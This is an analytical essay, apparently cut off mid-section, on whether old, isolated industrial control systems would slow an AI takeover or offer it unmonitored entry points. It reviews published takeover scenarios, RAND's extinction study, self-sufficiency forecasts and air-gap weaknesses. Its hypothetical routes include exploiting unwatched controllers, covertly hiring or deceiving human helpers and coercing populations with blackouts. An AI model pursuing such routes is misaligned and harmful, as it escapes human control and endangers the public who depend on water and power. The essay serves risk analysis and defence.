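# Legacy and air-gapped infrastructure in AI takeover scenarios: obstacle or unmonitored weakness?

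## Industrial control systems, air gaps and the two opposed claims

Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories depend on industrial control systems (ICS), which are the sensors, controllers, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process. Operational technology (OT) is the wider term for any hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email, payroll and billing. Much of this equipment is decades old. Some of it has no connection to any outside network, and people still operate some of it by hand.

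Some researchers think advanced AI systems could one day act outside human control. Such a system would need electricity, machines and spare parts to keep its position. Old, isolated infrastructure might get in the way, since software cannot turn a valve that has only a handwheel. The same infrastructure might also be the easiest way in, since a controller that has sat in a pump house for twenty years may have nobody watching it. Both claims are reasonable, and judging how far they conflict takes some knowledge of how a plant works.

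### One control loop in a water works

A town might pump treated water up into a tower and let gravity deliver it to the taps. A sensor in the tower measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. The PLC compares the reading with set points that an operator has chosen. If these are six and eight metres, the PLC starts the pump when the level falls below six and stops it when the level reaches eight. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output (water in the tower) feeds back into the input (the level reading). Each cycle runs without human involvement. The September 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from NIST, the US standards agency, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

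The operator watches the loop on a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms. The operator can change the set points there. A town with several towers and pumping stations adds a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, that polls the distant sites every few seconds or every minute over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The PLC at each site still switches the pump, so a broken link need not stop it. A real waterworks has many such loops. *What is operational technology (OT)?*, in the trade magazine WaterWorld, lists chlorine and pH measurement, filtration, chemical feed and mains pressure among their uses.

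Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts its systems into levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, also use the model in their guidance on putting AI into OT. In the example town, the sensor and pump sit at level 0, the PLC at level 1, and the operator screen and SCADA system at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network. Managers want to know how much water the plant pumped last month, so somebody links the historian to the business network. NIST recommends protecting that link with a buffer zone with firewalls, or a one-way gateway that lets readings out and nothing in. Field sites often have a second connection that lets a technician diagnose a fault without driving out.

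Processes that can explode or poison people usually also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state when it passes set limits. The typical users are chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. According to NIST, engineers historically kept these systems physically separate from the rest of the controls, though some modern designs join the two.

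### Why operators keep running and patch later

Water staff learn a different order of priorities from office IT, because a controller that restarts at the wrong moment can stop a pump, while an update on an office laptop takes ten minutes of its owner's time. *What Every Operator Needs to Know About Operational Technology Cybersecurity* (Mustard and Schultz, 2023) puts availability of the system first, integrity of its data second and confidentiality last.

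Patching conflicts with the first of these. NIST notes that owners must often schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and that both the vendor and the plant have to test a software change thoroughly before it is installed. Some processes must then be revalidated. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, cites similar reasons from Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, for why the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals are hard to patch: the manufacturer has to certify the fix, the plant may have to go offline, and "Sometimes, no fix exists." A known flaw can therefore stay open for a long time even in a well-run plant.

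The same reasoning keeps equipment in place. A company that has built, tested and tuned a controller for one process gains little by replacing it with a newer one, and the replacement brings an outage, new tests and some risk of breaking a process that worked. NIST gives the usual service life of OT components as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, against three to five for office IT. Many OT systems are therefore legacy systems, meaning that their maker has stopped supporting them or that they were designed before network security was a concern. Many such devices lack encryption, password protection or error logs, and don't have the spare computing power to add them. Their communications are often unprotected too. In February 2026, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, CISA complained that many owners still use industrial protocols that don't verify who sent a message, although secure versions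 have existed for over two decades.

### Old, isolated, manual and unmonitored

Equipment can be old, isolated, manually operated or unmonitored, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. The four are easy to confuse, and arguments about AI takeover go wrong when evidence for one is taken as evidence for another.

*Old* means legacy in the sense just given. An old system can still be connected, automatic and monitored. For example, a controller from the 1990s might run a pump automatically, take commands from a control centre over a telephone line, and send all its traffic past a device that records it for a security team.

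*Isolated* means behind an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and other networks. The usual glossary definition, quoted by Josefowitz (2022) in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, part of a mailing-list discussion of network security rules, requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them only by hand. A proposal in the same discussion would have added the words "or wirelessly". Data can still cross an air gap when a person carries it, and the Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had one. Isolation can also be intermittent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's checklist for water utilities, *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024), covers equipment "occasionally connected" to a network as well as equipment connected all the time. A new, fully automated and monitored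 system can also be isolated, such as a safety instrumented system installed last year with its own sensors and wiring and an event log that an engineer reads every week.

Isolation may also be deliberate. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had purposefully kept such technology out of his system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

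*Manual* means that people control the process. NIST describes a common arrangement in which sensors send readings to a monitoring station, a person interprets them, and nothing connects the sensors to any motor or valve. The station can be new, networked and staffed day and night, and the process is still manual. Manual operation can be permanent, or it can be a manual fallback, which means running a process by hand when its automatic control is lost or distrusted. A plant with a manual fallback normally runs automatically, so it is as exposed as any other automatic plant until someone takes over the controls.

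The term *unmonitored* needs the most care, because plants monitor two different things. Operators watch the process, including levels, pressures and alarms. Monitoring the control equipment means checking who connects to it and whether its program has changed, and many plants have nobody doing this. A controller installed last spring at a sewage pumping station, with a cellular link and no record of who uses it, is unmonitored in this second sense, though it is not old, isolated or manual. Watching the process does not make up for failing to monitor the equipment. According to a July 2026 US government advisory reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), hackers had tampered with PLC programs so that systems could enter unsafe conditions "without notifying operators of the anomalies".

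### Loss of control and AI takeover

The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI. The definition covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Control engineers use the same term for a much smaller problem, an operator's inability to command a process. Here it always has the AI meaning.

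*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) words the second half differently, as "no clear path to regaining control". The difference matters for infrastructure if, for example, people could stop a rogue AI system by switching off a country's power for a month. That path is clear but ruinous, so the case meets the Safety Report's definition but arguably not the Singapore one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the Safety Report's "either/or". It calls for response plans where regaining control would be extremely costly. Where regaining control would be impossible, no response would work, so the scheme calls for work beforehand to make it possible, even if still costly.

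AI takeover is a narrower term than loss of control. It means an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot take it back. If an AI system copied itself onto scattered servers and resisted every attempt to remove it, that would be a loss of control, but not a takeover if the system could do little from there.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is. The Safety Report records that some think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. The report lists three conditions that would all have to be met, which are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Old infrastructure affects the third, which the report divides into the criticality of the systems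 an AI deals with, its access to them, and its permissions, meaning the actions it is authorised to take. A power grid is highly critical whatever its age. A valve handwheel gives software no access. A controller that acts on any message it receives makes permissions irrelevant, because it never checks them.

### Three levels of physical power

"Physical control" covers too much to be useful, and the argument about old infrastructure turns on separating three levels of it.

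**Disruption** is stopping a process. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that in late July 2026 attackers shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, leaving the city of about 1,700 people for a time with only the water in its tower. Disruption requires little of an attacker, because a process can be stopped in many ways and any one of them is enough.

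**Steering** means making a process do what the intruder wants. The altered PLC programs in the July advisory come closer to this, since the process kept running while its behaviour changed. For full steering, the intruder also has to choose a state, bring the process to it and hold it there despite disturbances, alarms and operators who may notice. This requires knowing the particular plant, including which readings to trust.

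**Sustained operation** means keeping a process running for years. Pumps wear out, chemicals run low and storms bring down lines, and someone has to go and fix these problems. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need in order to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He wrote the list for containment, which means stopping an AI system already outside human control from acting or spreading, but the system would also have to keep everything on it in repair.

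An attacker does not necessarily progress through the levels in order. An AI system that could black out a region might not know how to run the grid there, and the blackout would harm the system too if its data centres drew power from that grid.

### The brake claim and the blind-spot claim

The brake claim is that old, isolated or manual infrastructure slows or limits an AI system's physical power. Set out as an argument:

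1. To hold decisive power, an AI system must steer physical processes and keep them running for years; stopping them is not enough.
2. Software can affect a process only through equipment that accepts its commands, or through people or robots who act for it.
3. Much existing infrastructure is isolated, or manual, or so old and so particular to its site that commanding it well takes knowledge few people have.
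4. Owners replace such equipment slowly.
5. So for years to come, this infrastructure will slow or limit an AI system's physical power.

In his own proposals, Gruetzemacher similarly argues that defenders need not outsmart a superintelligent system if they can build on physical and mathematical constraints it cannot get around. He cites earlier RAND Corporation work on forcing such a system towards routes with a real chance of failure or detection. One of those routes is persuading people, which also weakens premise 2, because a convincing phone call could persuade someone to turn a handwheel that software cannot move. RAND's argument concerns constraints that engineers design on purpose, whereas premise 3 relies largely on obstacles that remain only because nobody has upgraded the equipment. Researchers can partly test the last part of premise 3, about specialist knowledge, in a cyber range,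 a simulated network built for testing attack and defence.

The blind-spot claim is that the same infrastructure gives an AI system weak and unwatched points of entry:

1. An AI system trying to gain physical access can choose among many targets, so the weakest ones matter most.
2. Old control equipment often has known flaws that its owners cannot quickly patch, and often obeys commands without checking who sent them.
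3. Much of it is connected to other networks, all the time or now and then.
4. On much of it, nobody would notice an intruder.
5. So this infrastructure gives an AI system weak and unwatched points of entry.

*(Gen)AI vs (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity*, an MIT research poster by Zhang, Pal and Siegel, gives nearly the same premises: legacy systems, difficult patching, poor visibility, the merging of office and plant networks, and a lack of security awareness among staff. It says generative AI can exploit each of these. The poster does not measure them, and "much of it" in premises 3 and 4 needs figures to support it.

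The two claims are usually about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The brake claim is that isolated or manual equipment would make it hard for an AI to steer infrastructure and keep it running. The blind-spot claim is that old, unmonitored equipment could give an AI an entry point, which is enough to cause disruption. Both can apply to the same site, which can have an unmonitored controller on a cellular link in one building and a pump with a hand switch in the next.

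Braham and its neighbours had roughly that combination. The attacks reached over 30 Minnesota water systems, and state officials said that most of the confirmed ones involved technology for remotely monitoring and controlling equipment, which fits the blind-spot claim. The outcomes in Plymouth and Braham fit the brake claim. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that officials in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff cut the devices off from the cellular network and ran the system by hand, with no effect on water levels or quality. In Braham, the flow was back within about two hours, and the tower usually holds two days' supply.

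It is a little uncertain, though, whether manual control deserves the credit for the recovery in Braham. McLaughlin reported that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump, while ASIS International, citing CBS News, said they isolated the affected system and restored a backup. If the second account is right, workers repaired the automation using a good backup, which is not a property of old equipment. The attackers were also human, as far as anyone has said, and officials suspected Iran without formally naming a culprit. They shut things down in a way that staff noticed by Monday morning, whereas an intruder who wanted to control the plant would have had good reason to leave the pump running.

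The two claims do conflict over whether an intruder could steer an old plant. If running the plant takes knowledge that mainly a few operators have, an intruder at the controls can do little except break things, and the plant remains an obstacle to takeover. But if nobody is monitoring the controls, the intruder has months to record how the plant responds and work out how to run it.

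## What an AI takeover would need from physical infrastructure

The brake claim assumes that an AI system must steer physical processes, and keep them running for years, before it can hold decisive power. Not all writers of takeover scenarios accept this, partly because their scenarios have different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in material comfort but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's long-term course. It adds that showing AI could cause severe disruption does not show it could cause any of these outcomes.

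For infrastructure, takeover outcomes differ mainly in what happens to the workforce. An AI system can leave people working in the control rooms if it lets them live, but it has to replace them before it kills everybody.

### How the published scenarios differ

The most discussed recent scenario is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the plot, in which an AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and makes itself superintelligent. It then invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

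Holden Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* does not depend on such an invention. Its AI systems are no smarter than people, but they win because their numbers and resources soon rival those of human civilisation. Other scenarios rely on human help. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, cites *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI system gets people to provide the infrastructure it needs.

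An AI could also take over by force without mass killing. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone and that a sufficient show of strength makes the rest give in. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers a rogue AI agent or hostile state that turns robots already in civilian use against infrastructure. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the AI agents control water and power systems as well as robots.

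AI systems might also gain power without an attack. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks people could lose control either quickly, to a rogue AI, or gradually.

| Scenario | Who runs power, water and factories afterwards | Physical power the AI system needs |
|---|---|---|
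| Deliberate extinction | The AI system alone | Steering, then sustained operation without people |
| Surrender to a show of force | People, under orders | Disruption, or a believable threat of it |
| *AI 2027* | People at first, then the machines they helped to build | Sustained operation, with human help at the start |
| Human-level AI in vast numbers | The AI population, on a scale to rival humanity's | Sustained operation |
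| Hijacked robots | Whoever ran them before, once they have repaired the damage | Disruption |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems that people have put in charge | Steering and sustained operation, both authorised |
| Sable | People, until the microscopic factories exist | Sustained operation, in the end with new machinery only |

Sustained operation appears in most rows, which supports the first premise of the brake claim. But that premise leaves open who does the work. If a population surrenders, the staff who know a forty-year-old pumping station keep running it, so its age and handwheels don't slow the new regime down. The brake claim is much stronger where the AI system has to operate the infrastructure without them.

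### RAND's extinction report

The RAND Corporation studied that harder case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

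RAND researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate warming of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes findings from their full report. They found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction through nuclear war. They could neither establish a likely extinction risk from pandemics nor rule one out, because some communities would isolate themselves and an AI system would have to reach them. They considered deliberate warming a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not say what AI would contribute to it.

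In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI system would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery under computer control;
3. the means to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deceit to get people's help and stay hidden.

The second capability is close to steering, and the third is sustained operation. Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out". Still, he does not rule out extinction and thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

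This is a desk study by three people, and its result depends on the cases they chose. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a far more intelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to the three threats RAND researchers thought of. That is fair, though it would apply to any list. Its more important objection here is that an AI system could take control first and cause extinction later, or never. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered, so the deaths needed for control were roughly 0.01% of the population.

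The comparison is weak in one respect, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could see who disobeyed. An AI system issuing threats from a data centre would need some equivalent, such as robots, cameras or human collaborators. It would have to keep these working even after a surrender, though that is far less to maintain than a whole economy.

### The dependence argument

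The third item on RAND's list summarises a longer argument. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system of the present kind would destroy itself by killing all humans. Such a system needs power, chips, cooling and repair, and people provide all of them.

Electricity is the most urgent need. Large data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and their computers stop soon after the power does. Without cooling, chips overheat and shut down. Transformers, fans and pumps break over months and years, and somebody has to make and fit the spares. The chips last about five to seven years, by AI Impacts' estimate. Replacements come through one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in their workers' heads. The power lines, gas pipelines and water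 mains that serve even new data centres are often old, so an AI system depends on legacy infrastructure whether or not it breaks into any.

An AI system planning to stay in existence therefore has a strong reason not to wreck the power grid. RAND's team made the same point about the pandemic case, judging that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

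An AI system would have less reason for restraint than this argument suggests, though. A blackout in one region would do little harm to a system with copies running in several others, and threatening a blackout would do it no harm. An AI system would also have no such reason to hold back if its goal didn't require its own survival, or if it had misjudged how much it needed people. Most importantly, the argument only gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive and working, which it could do while ruling them. Cotra herself concedes that AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks.

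How long the dependence will last is a separate matter, and forecasters are far apart on it.

### Robots and the self-sufficiency forecasts

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposes a test of whether AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She calls systems that could do this a self-sufficient AI population. They would have to repair the grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations, and later find substitutes for whatever ran short. She says today's systems clearly cannot. In January 2026 she thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

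In another issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of a sector. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all in it with no people involved. Farming is nowhere near this stage because, although tractors do most of the heavy work, output would fall to zero if nobody drove or repaired them. At "parity", removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. Cotra expects AI research to pass these stages first, followed by AI production (chips, chip plants, power stations and so on).

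An AI would depend on human workers until machines could keep production running without them, and that point can come very late. A supply chain that is 99% automated still stops without people if the remaining 1% includes a job no machine can do.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that last part will take decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he gives a median forecast of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His main doubts are that robots' hands are much worse than human hands at tasks such as gripping an object without crushing it, and that robots break down. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory. Cotra suspects that the larger problem is the robots' control software, which is improving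 quickly.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. The robots could do little useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become really useful and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Supplies of high-precision reducers, the gearing between a motor and a joint, would also limit output. They conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

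How much those robots could do depends on Lee's point about breakdowns. If factories made ten million robots a year and each worked for five years, about 50 million would be working at any time. If each wore out after a week and nobody could repair it, only about 190,000 would be. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee accepted that figure, though Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count. Comparing these numbers suggests that durability matters at least as much as the number of robots built.

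Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their figures could be too low for the later years. Even so, by their estimates, a world with millions of capable robots is some years away, and one in which robots maintain every mine, substation and chip plant is further away.

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on the industry's unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error. The profit argument is convincing for chip plants, because AI companies want more chips than the industry can make. It is less convincing for a small town's waterworks,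 where nobody would make much money from recording what the senior operator knows, so AI systems would have to learn mostly by trial and error.

The same robots could make a takeover easier even before they made AI self-sufficient. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. They add that if robots have taken over repair work by then, there may be few trained people to restore damaged services. One remedy they propose is to favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. Lee expects the market to do this anyway, because a machine bolted to the floor, with a person to carry parts to it, is usually cheaper than a humanoid.

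### Paid, deceived and directed helpers

An AI system without enough robots could use people for physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might hire them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. It would not have to tell them who they were working for, and contractors doing jobs such as replacing a transformer rarely ask who owns the building.

This is a good answer to the claim that software cannot act without a body, but a weaker answer to the dependence argument because of the number of people it would require. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people with head cameras and earpieces could sustain an AI population by following its instructions. Lee agrees that something like this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Much of the work is scattered, since somebody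 has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to join a cable.

Nobody could maintain a secret workforce of that size, but the AI system may not need one. Utilities, mining companies and chip makers already employ these people, who would keep coming to work as long as the economy functioned. A covert AI system could rely on their labour and recruit helpers only for the few tasks that ordinary business would not do for it. Even a few helpers undermine the brake claim, because they can reach isolated and manual equipment, but the AI system would still need a functioning society.

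Cotra points out that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes important for takeover. Automation reduces the number of people needed, even if it never reaches zero.

### Data centres with their own generation

Some AI developers already run gas turbines beside their data centres. Such a site can keep running when the public grid fails, so a blackout would hurt the surrounding population more than the AI system. This considerably weakens the argument that an AI's dependence on the grid would deter it from disrupting it.

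On-site generation changes little for sustained operation. The turbines need gas from a pipeline, which depends on wells and compressors that other people run. They also need skilled maintenance and parts from a few manufacturers. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel, but they wear out too, and the chips inside the building would still need replacing after several years. On-site generation could keep the AI system running for days to perhaps some years, depending on the equipment, and the system would have to become self-sufficient in that time.

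*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the most capable models currently need expensive chips and large data centres that use a lot of power and cooling. If capable systems needed fewer resources, their dependence on physical infrastructure would fall towards that of ordinary software. A system that could run on a few scattered servers would be much harder to shut down by cutting off its electricity, though it would have fewer copies and less computing power to run an economy.

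An AI system would find it harder to grow than to survive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI systems that improve their own software while the supply of computing power grows by 25% a year, limited by how fast power, cooling and buildings can be constructed. Construction does not hold the software back if there is a large surplus of computing power when human-level AI arrives, but if there is too little, the software may be ready before anybody can deploy it. The figures are illustrative, but they describe a limit that an AI system could not remove by thinking harder, unless it found another way to build.

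### A superintelligence that needs no existing infrastructure

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would find one, for reasons they give in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book. They start from the fact that self-copying factories already exist. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. It contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build a vast range of proteins from genetic instructions. Physics therefore permits tiny factories that run on sunlight, copy themselves and build other things to order. At one doubling a day, one factory would become about a billion in a month.

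They argue that biology is only a lower limit. Natural selection works through small changes, nearly all of which must be useful on their own, and it builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces. A designer who can plan ahead and use stronger materials should do better, as human engineers already do in many fields.

If they are right, both claims about old infrastructure become irrelevant. An AI system with such factories would not need to control a water pump, so a pump it could not control would not slow it down, and it would have no use for an unmonitored controller. The dependence argument would also fail, because the system could make its own power and computers.

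Yudkowsky and Soares's view assumes that somebody builds a true superintelligence, that it could invent these machines quickly and with little laboratory work, and that nobody stops it in the meantime. They believe that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that the need for physical experiments would probably not hinder it much.

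The second assumption is the hardest to test. Algae are evidence that self-copying factories are possible, but not of how long it takes to design one. The supplement cites the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 calculation of how small a speck of material could hold every book ever written. More than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh of that information in a larger space. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly count this as an impressive forecast, but it also shows that engineers can work for decades towards a density that physics allows without reaching it. They would reply that an AI would think much faster than those engineers did.

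Kraus accepts that an AI system's methods could greatly speed up research, but he doubts that they would make microscopic factories easy to build, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, some on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agents to collude against people, but Kraus answers that preventing this might not require perfect alignment. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of the book's premises.

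Lee objects on engineering grounds that copying what living things do might require a new kind of technology and take decades, even with very intelligent AI. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, but nobody can build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. Cotra disagrees about the speed, and thinks it is hard to show that this shorter route is very unlikely.

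Progress in reasoning does not settle the dispute. Sable's story opens with a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem. But proving it does not require a laboratory, and mathematical skill alone does not provide electricity or repair crews.

In the book, Sable starts its pandemic before it becomes superintelligent or has any microscopic factories, and the plague lasts for years. Until the factories work, Sable runs on ordinary chips and electricity, so it needs enough people to stay healthy and at work to keep both available.

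## How far physical separation keeps an attacker out

An AI system that still depends on existing power stations and waterworks has to reach their controls, and an air gap is the most obvious obstacle. No attacker, however capable, can reach an isolated controller from a distance, and the brake claim relies heavily on this. But isolated plants still take deliveries, call out technicians and employ people, and some supposedly isolated systems turn out to be connected.

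### What an air gap removes

If the PLC at a town's water tower has a cellular link, an intruder on another continent who gets into that link can send a command, watch the water level change, and send a different command if the first had the wrong effect. Without the link, the intruder can't do any of this from outside.

Physical separation hinders attackers most by removing remote access, which intruders often use. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *Launched*, the announcement of its 2026 annual review, that 73% of all the incidents it has ever responded to involved compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host, two common ways for staff to log in remotely. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 22% reported an incident in the past year, and half of those incidents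 involved unauthorised access from outside. Dragos sees only the companies that call it in, and the SANS incidents involving outside access came from only about 36 organisations, but both figures suggest that intruders often get in remotely.

Less obviously, an air gap also deprives an outside attacker of live feedback. Operators steer a process by checking a reading, making a change and checking again. An attacker who can't see the readings has to plan every change beforehand, from knowledge of that particular plant, and can't correct mistakes. An attacker needs little feedback to stop a process but a lot to steer it, and running a plant for years without any would be close to impossible. An air gap therefore protects best against the kinds of control that most takeover scenarios require.

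Physical separation also makes data hard to get out. Anyone who wants to learn how a plant behaves would want its drawings, settings and a few months of readings. At an isolated plant the readings stay on site, but the drawings and settings may not, since the firms that designed and installed the equipment often keep copies. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, tells owners to consider how each supplier handles their designs and configurations.

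Physical separation also cuts off defenders' remote access. A security team at head office can't monitor an isolated controller, and the manufacturer can't diagnose a fault without sending someone. Unless staff on site check the equipment, isolation can leave it unmonitored.

### What still goes in

*Building a Resilient World*, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, lists some of what still has to move between an isolated control network and the outside. Configuration files, software patches, and files from contractors and the firms that assemble control systems all go in. New equipment arrives with its software already installed, and the NCSC warns that a product may contain hidden or undocumented devices that change what it can connect to. Staff also have physical access to the controls as part of their job.

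Each visit or delivery may carry very little risk, but a plant has many of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every maintenance visit has a 0.1% chance of bringing in something hostile, that the visits are independent of one another, and that a plant has 50 a year. The chance that *n* visits all pass safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- After one year, or 50 visits, it is about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of at least one hostile entry.
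- After ten years, or 500 visits, it is about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance.

Nobody has measured the 0.1% risk per visit, and the true figure would be close to zero at a plant that no one was trying to enter. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how the result changes with better inspection or fewer visits. If staff inspected every file and laptop well enough to cut the risk per visit to a tenth, the ten-year figure would fall from 39% to about 5%. Cutting visits to one a month instead would lower it to 11%.

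The number of plants matters even more. An attacker who tried 100 such plants for a year would have a better than 99% chance of getting something into at least one, but on average would get into only five. One might be enough for an AI system trying to cause a disruption somewhere, but five would be far too few for a system that needed to run all 100. Air gaps can therefore be a poor defence against disruption but still a good one, at least for some years, against a takeover of a whole country's infrastructure.

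Getting in is also only the start, because an intruder that has crossed an air gap still has no live feedback.

### One-way gateways

A data diode, also called a one-way gateway (NIST, *Data Diode* glossary entry), keeps part of an air gap's protection while letting managers see the plant's readings. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and a light detector at the office end. Because the office end has no light source, software there can't send anything back, even if an attacker has a password or finds a flaw in a program.

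A gateway that only lets data out of the plant blocks incoming commands, but it exposes readings that an air gap would keep inside. An intruder in the business network could see the same readings as the managers and use them to learn about the plant. Updates and new settings still have to get into the plant some other way.

The gateway is easily confused with a weaker arrangement, in which every connection to a control network starts from inside it. NCSC recommends this so that the network has no open entrance for outsiders to try. The advice is good, but replies still travel back along these connections, and the restriction depends on software. NCSC also recommends switching links on only when someone needs them. A link that is on for two hours a week is available about 1% of the time, which should defeat most opportunists but does less against an intruder who can wait.

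| Arrangement | Commands from outside | Live readings visible outside | What still goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent link behind a firewall | Possible for anyone who gets past the firewall | Yes | Network traffic, files, parts and people |
| Link switched on when needed | Possible while it is on | While it is on | The same, with less network traffic |
| One-way gateway pointing outwards | Blocked | Yes | Files, parts and people |
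| Air gap | Blocked | No | Files, parts and people |

### How many isolated sites are really isolated

The best-known official figures on network separation date from 25 May 2011, when Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told a hearing of the US House of Representatives about hundreds of vulnerability assessments in the private sector. The assessors had never found the control network separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

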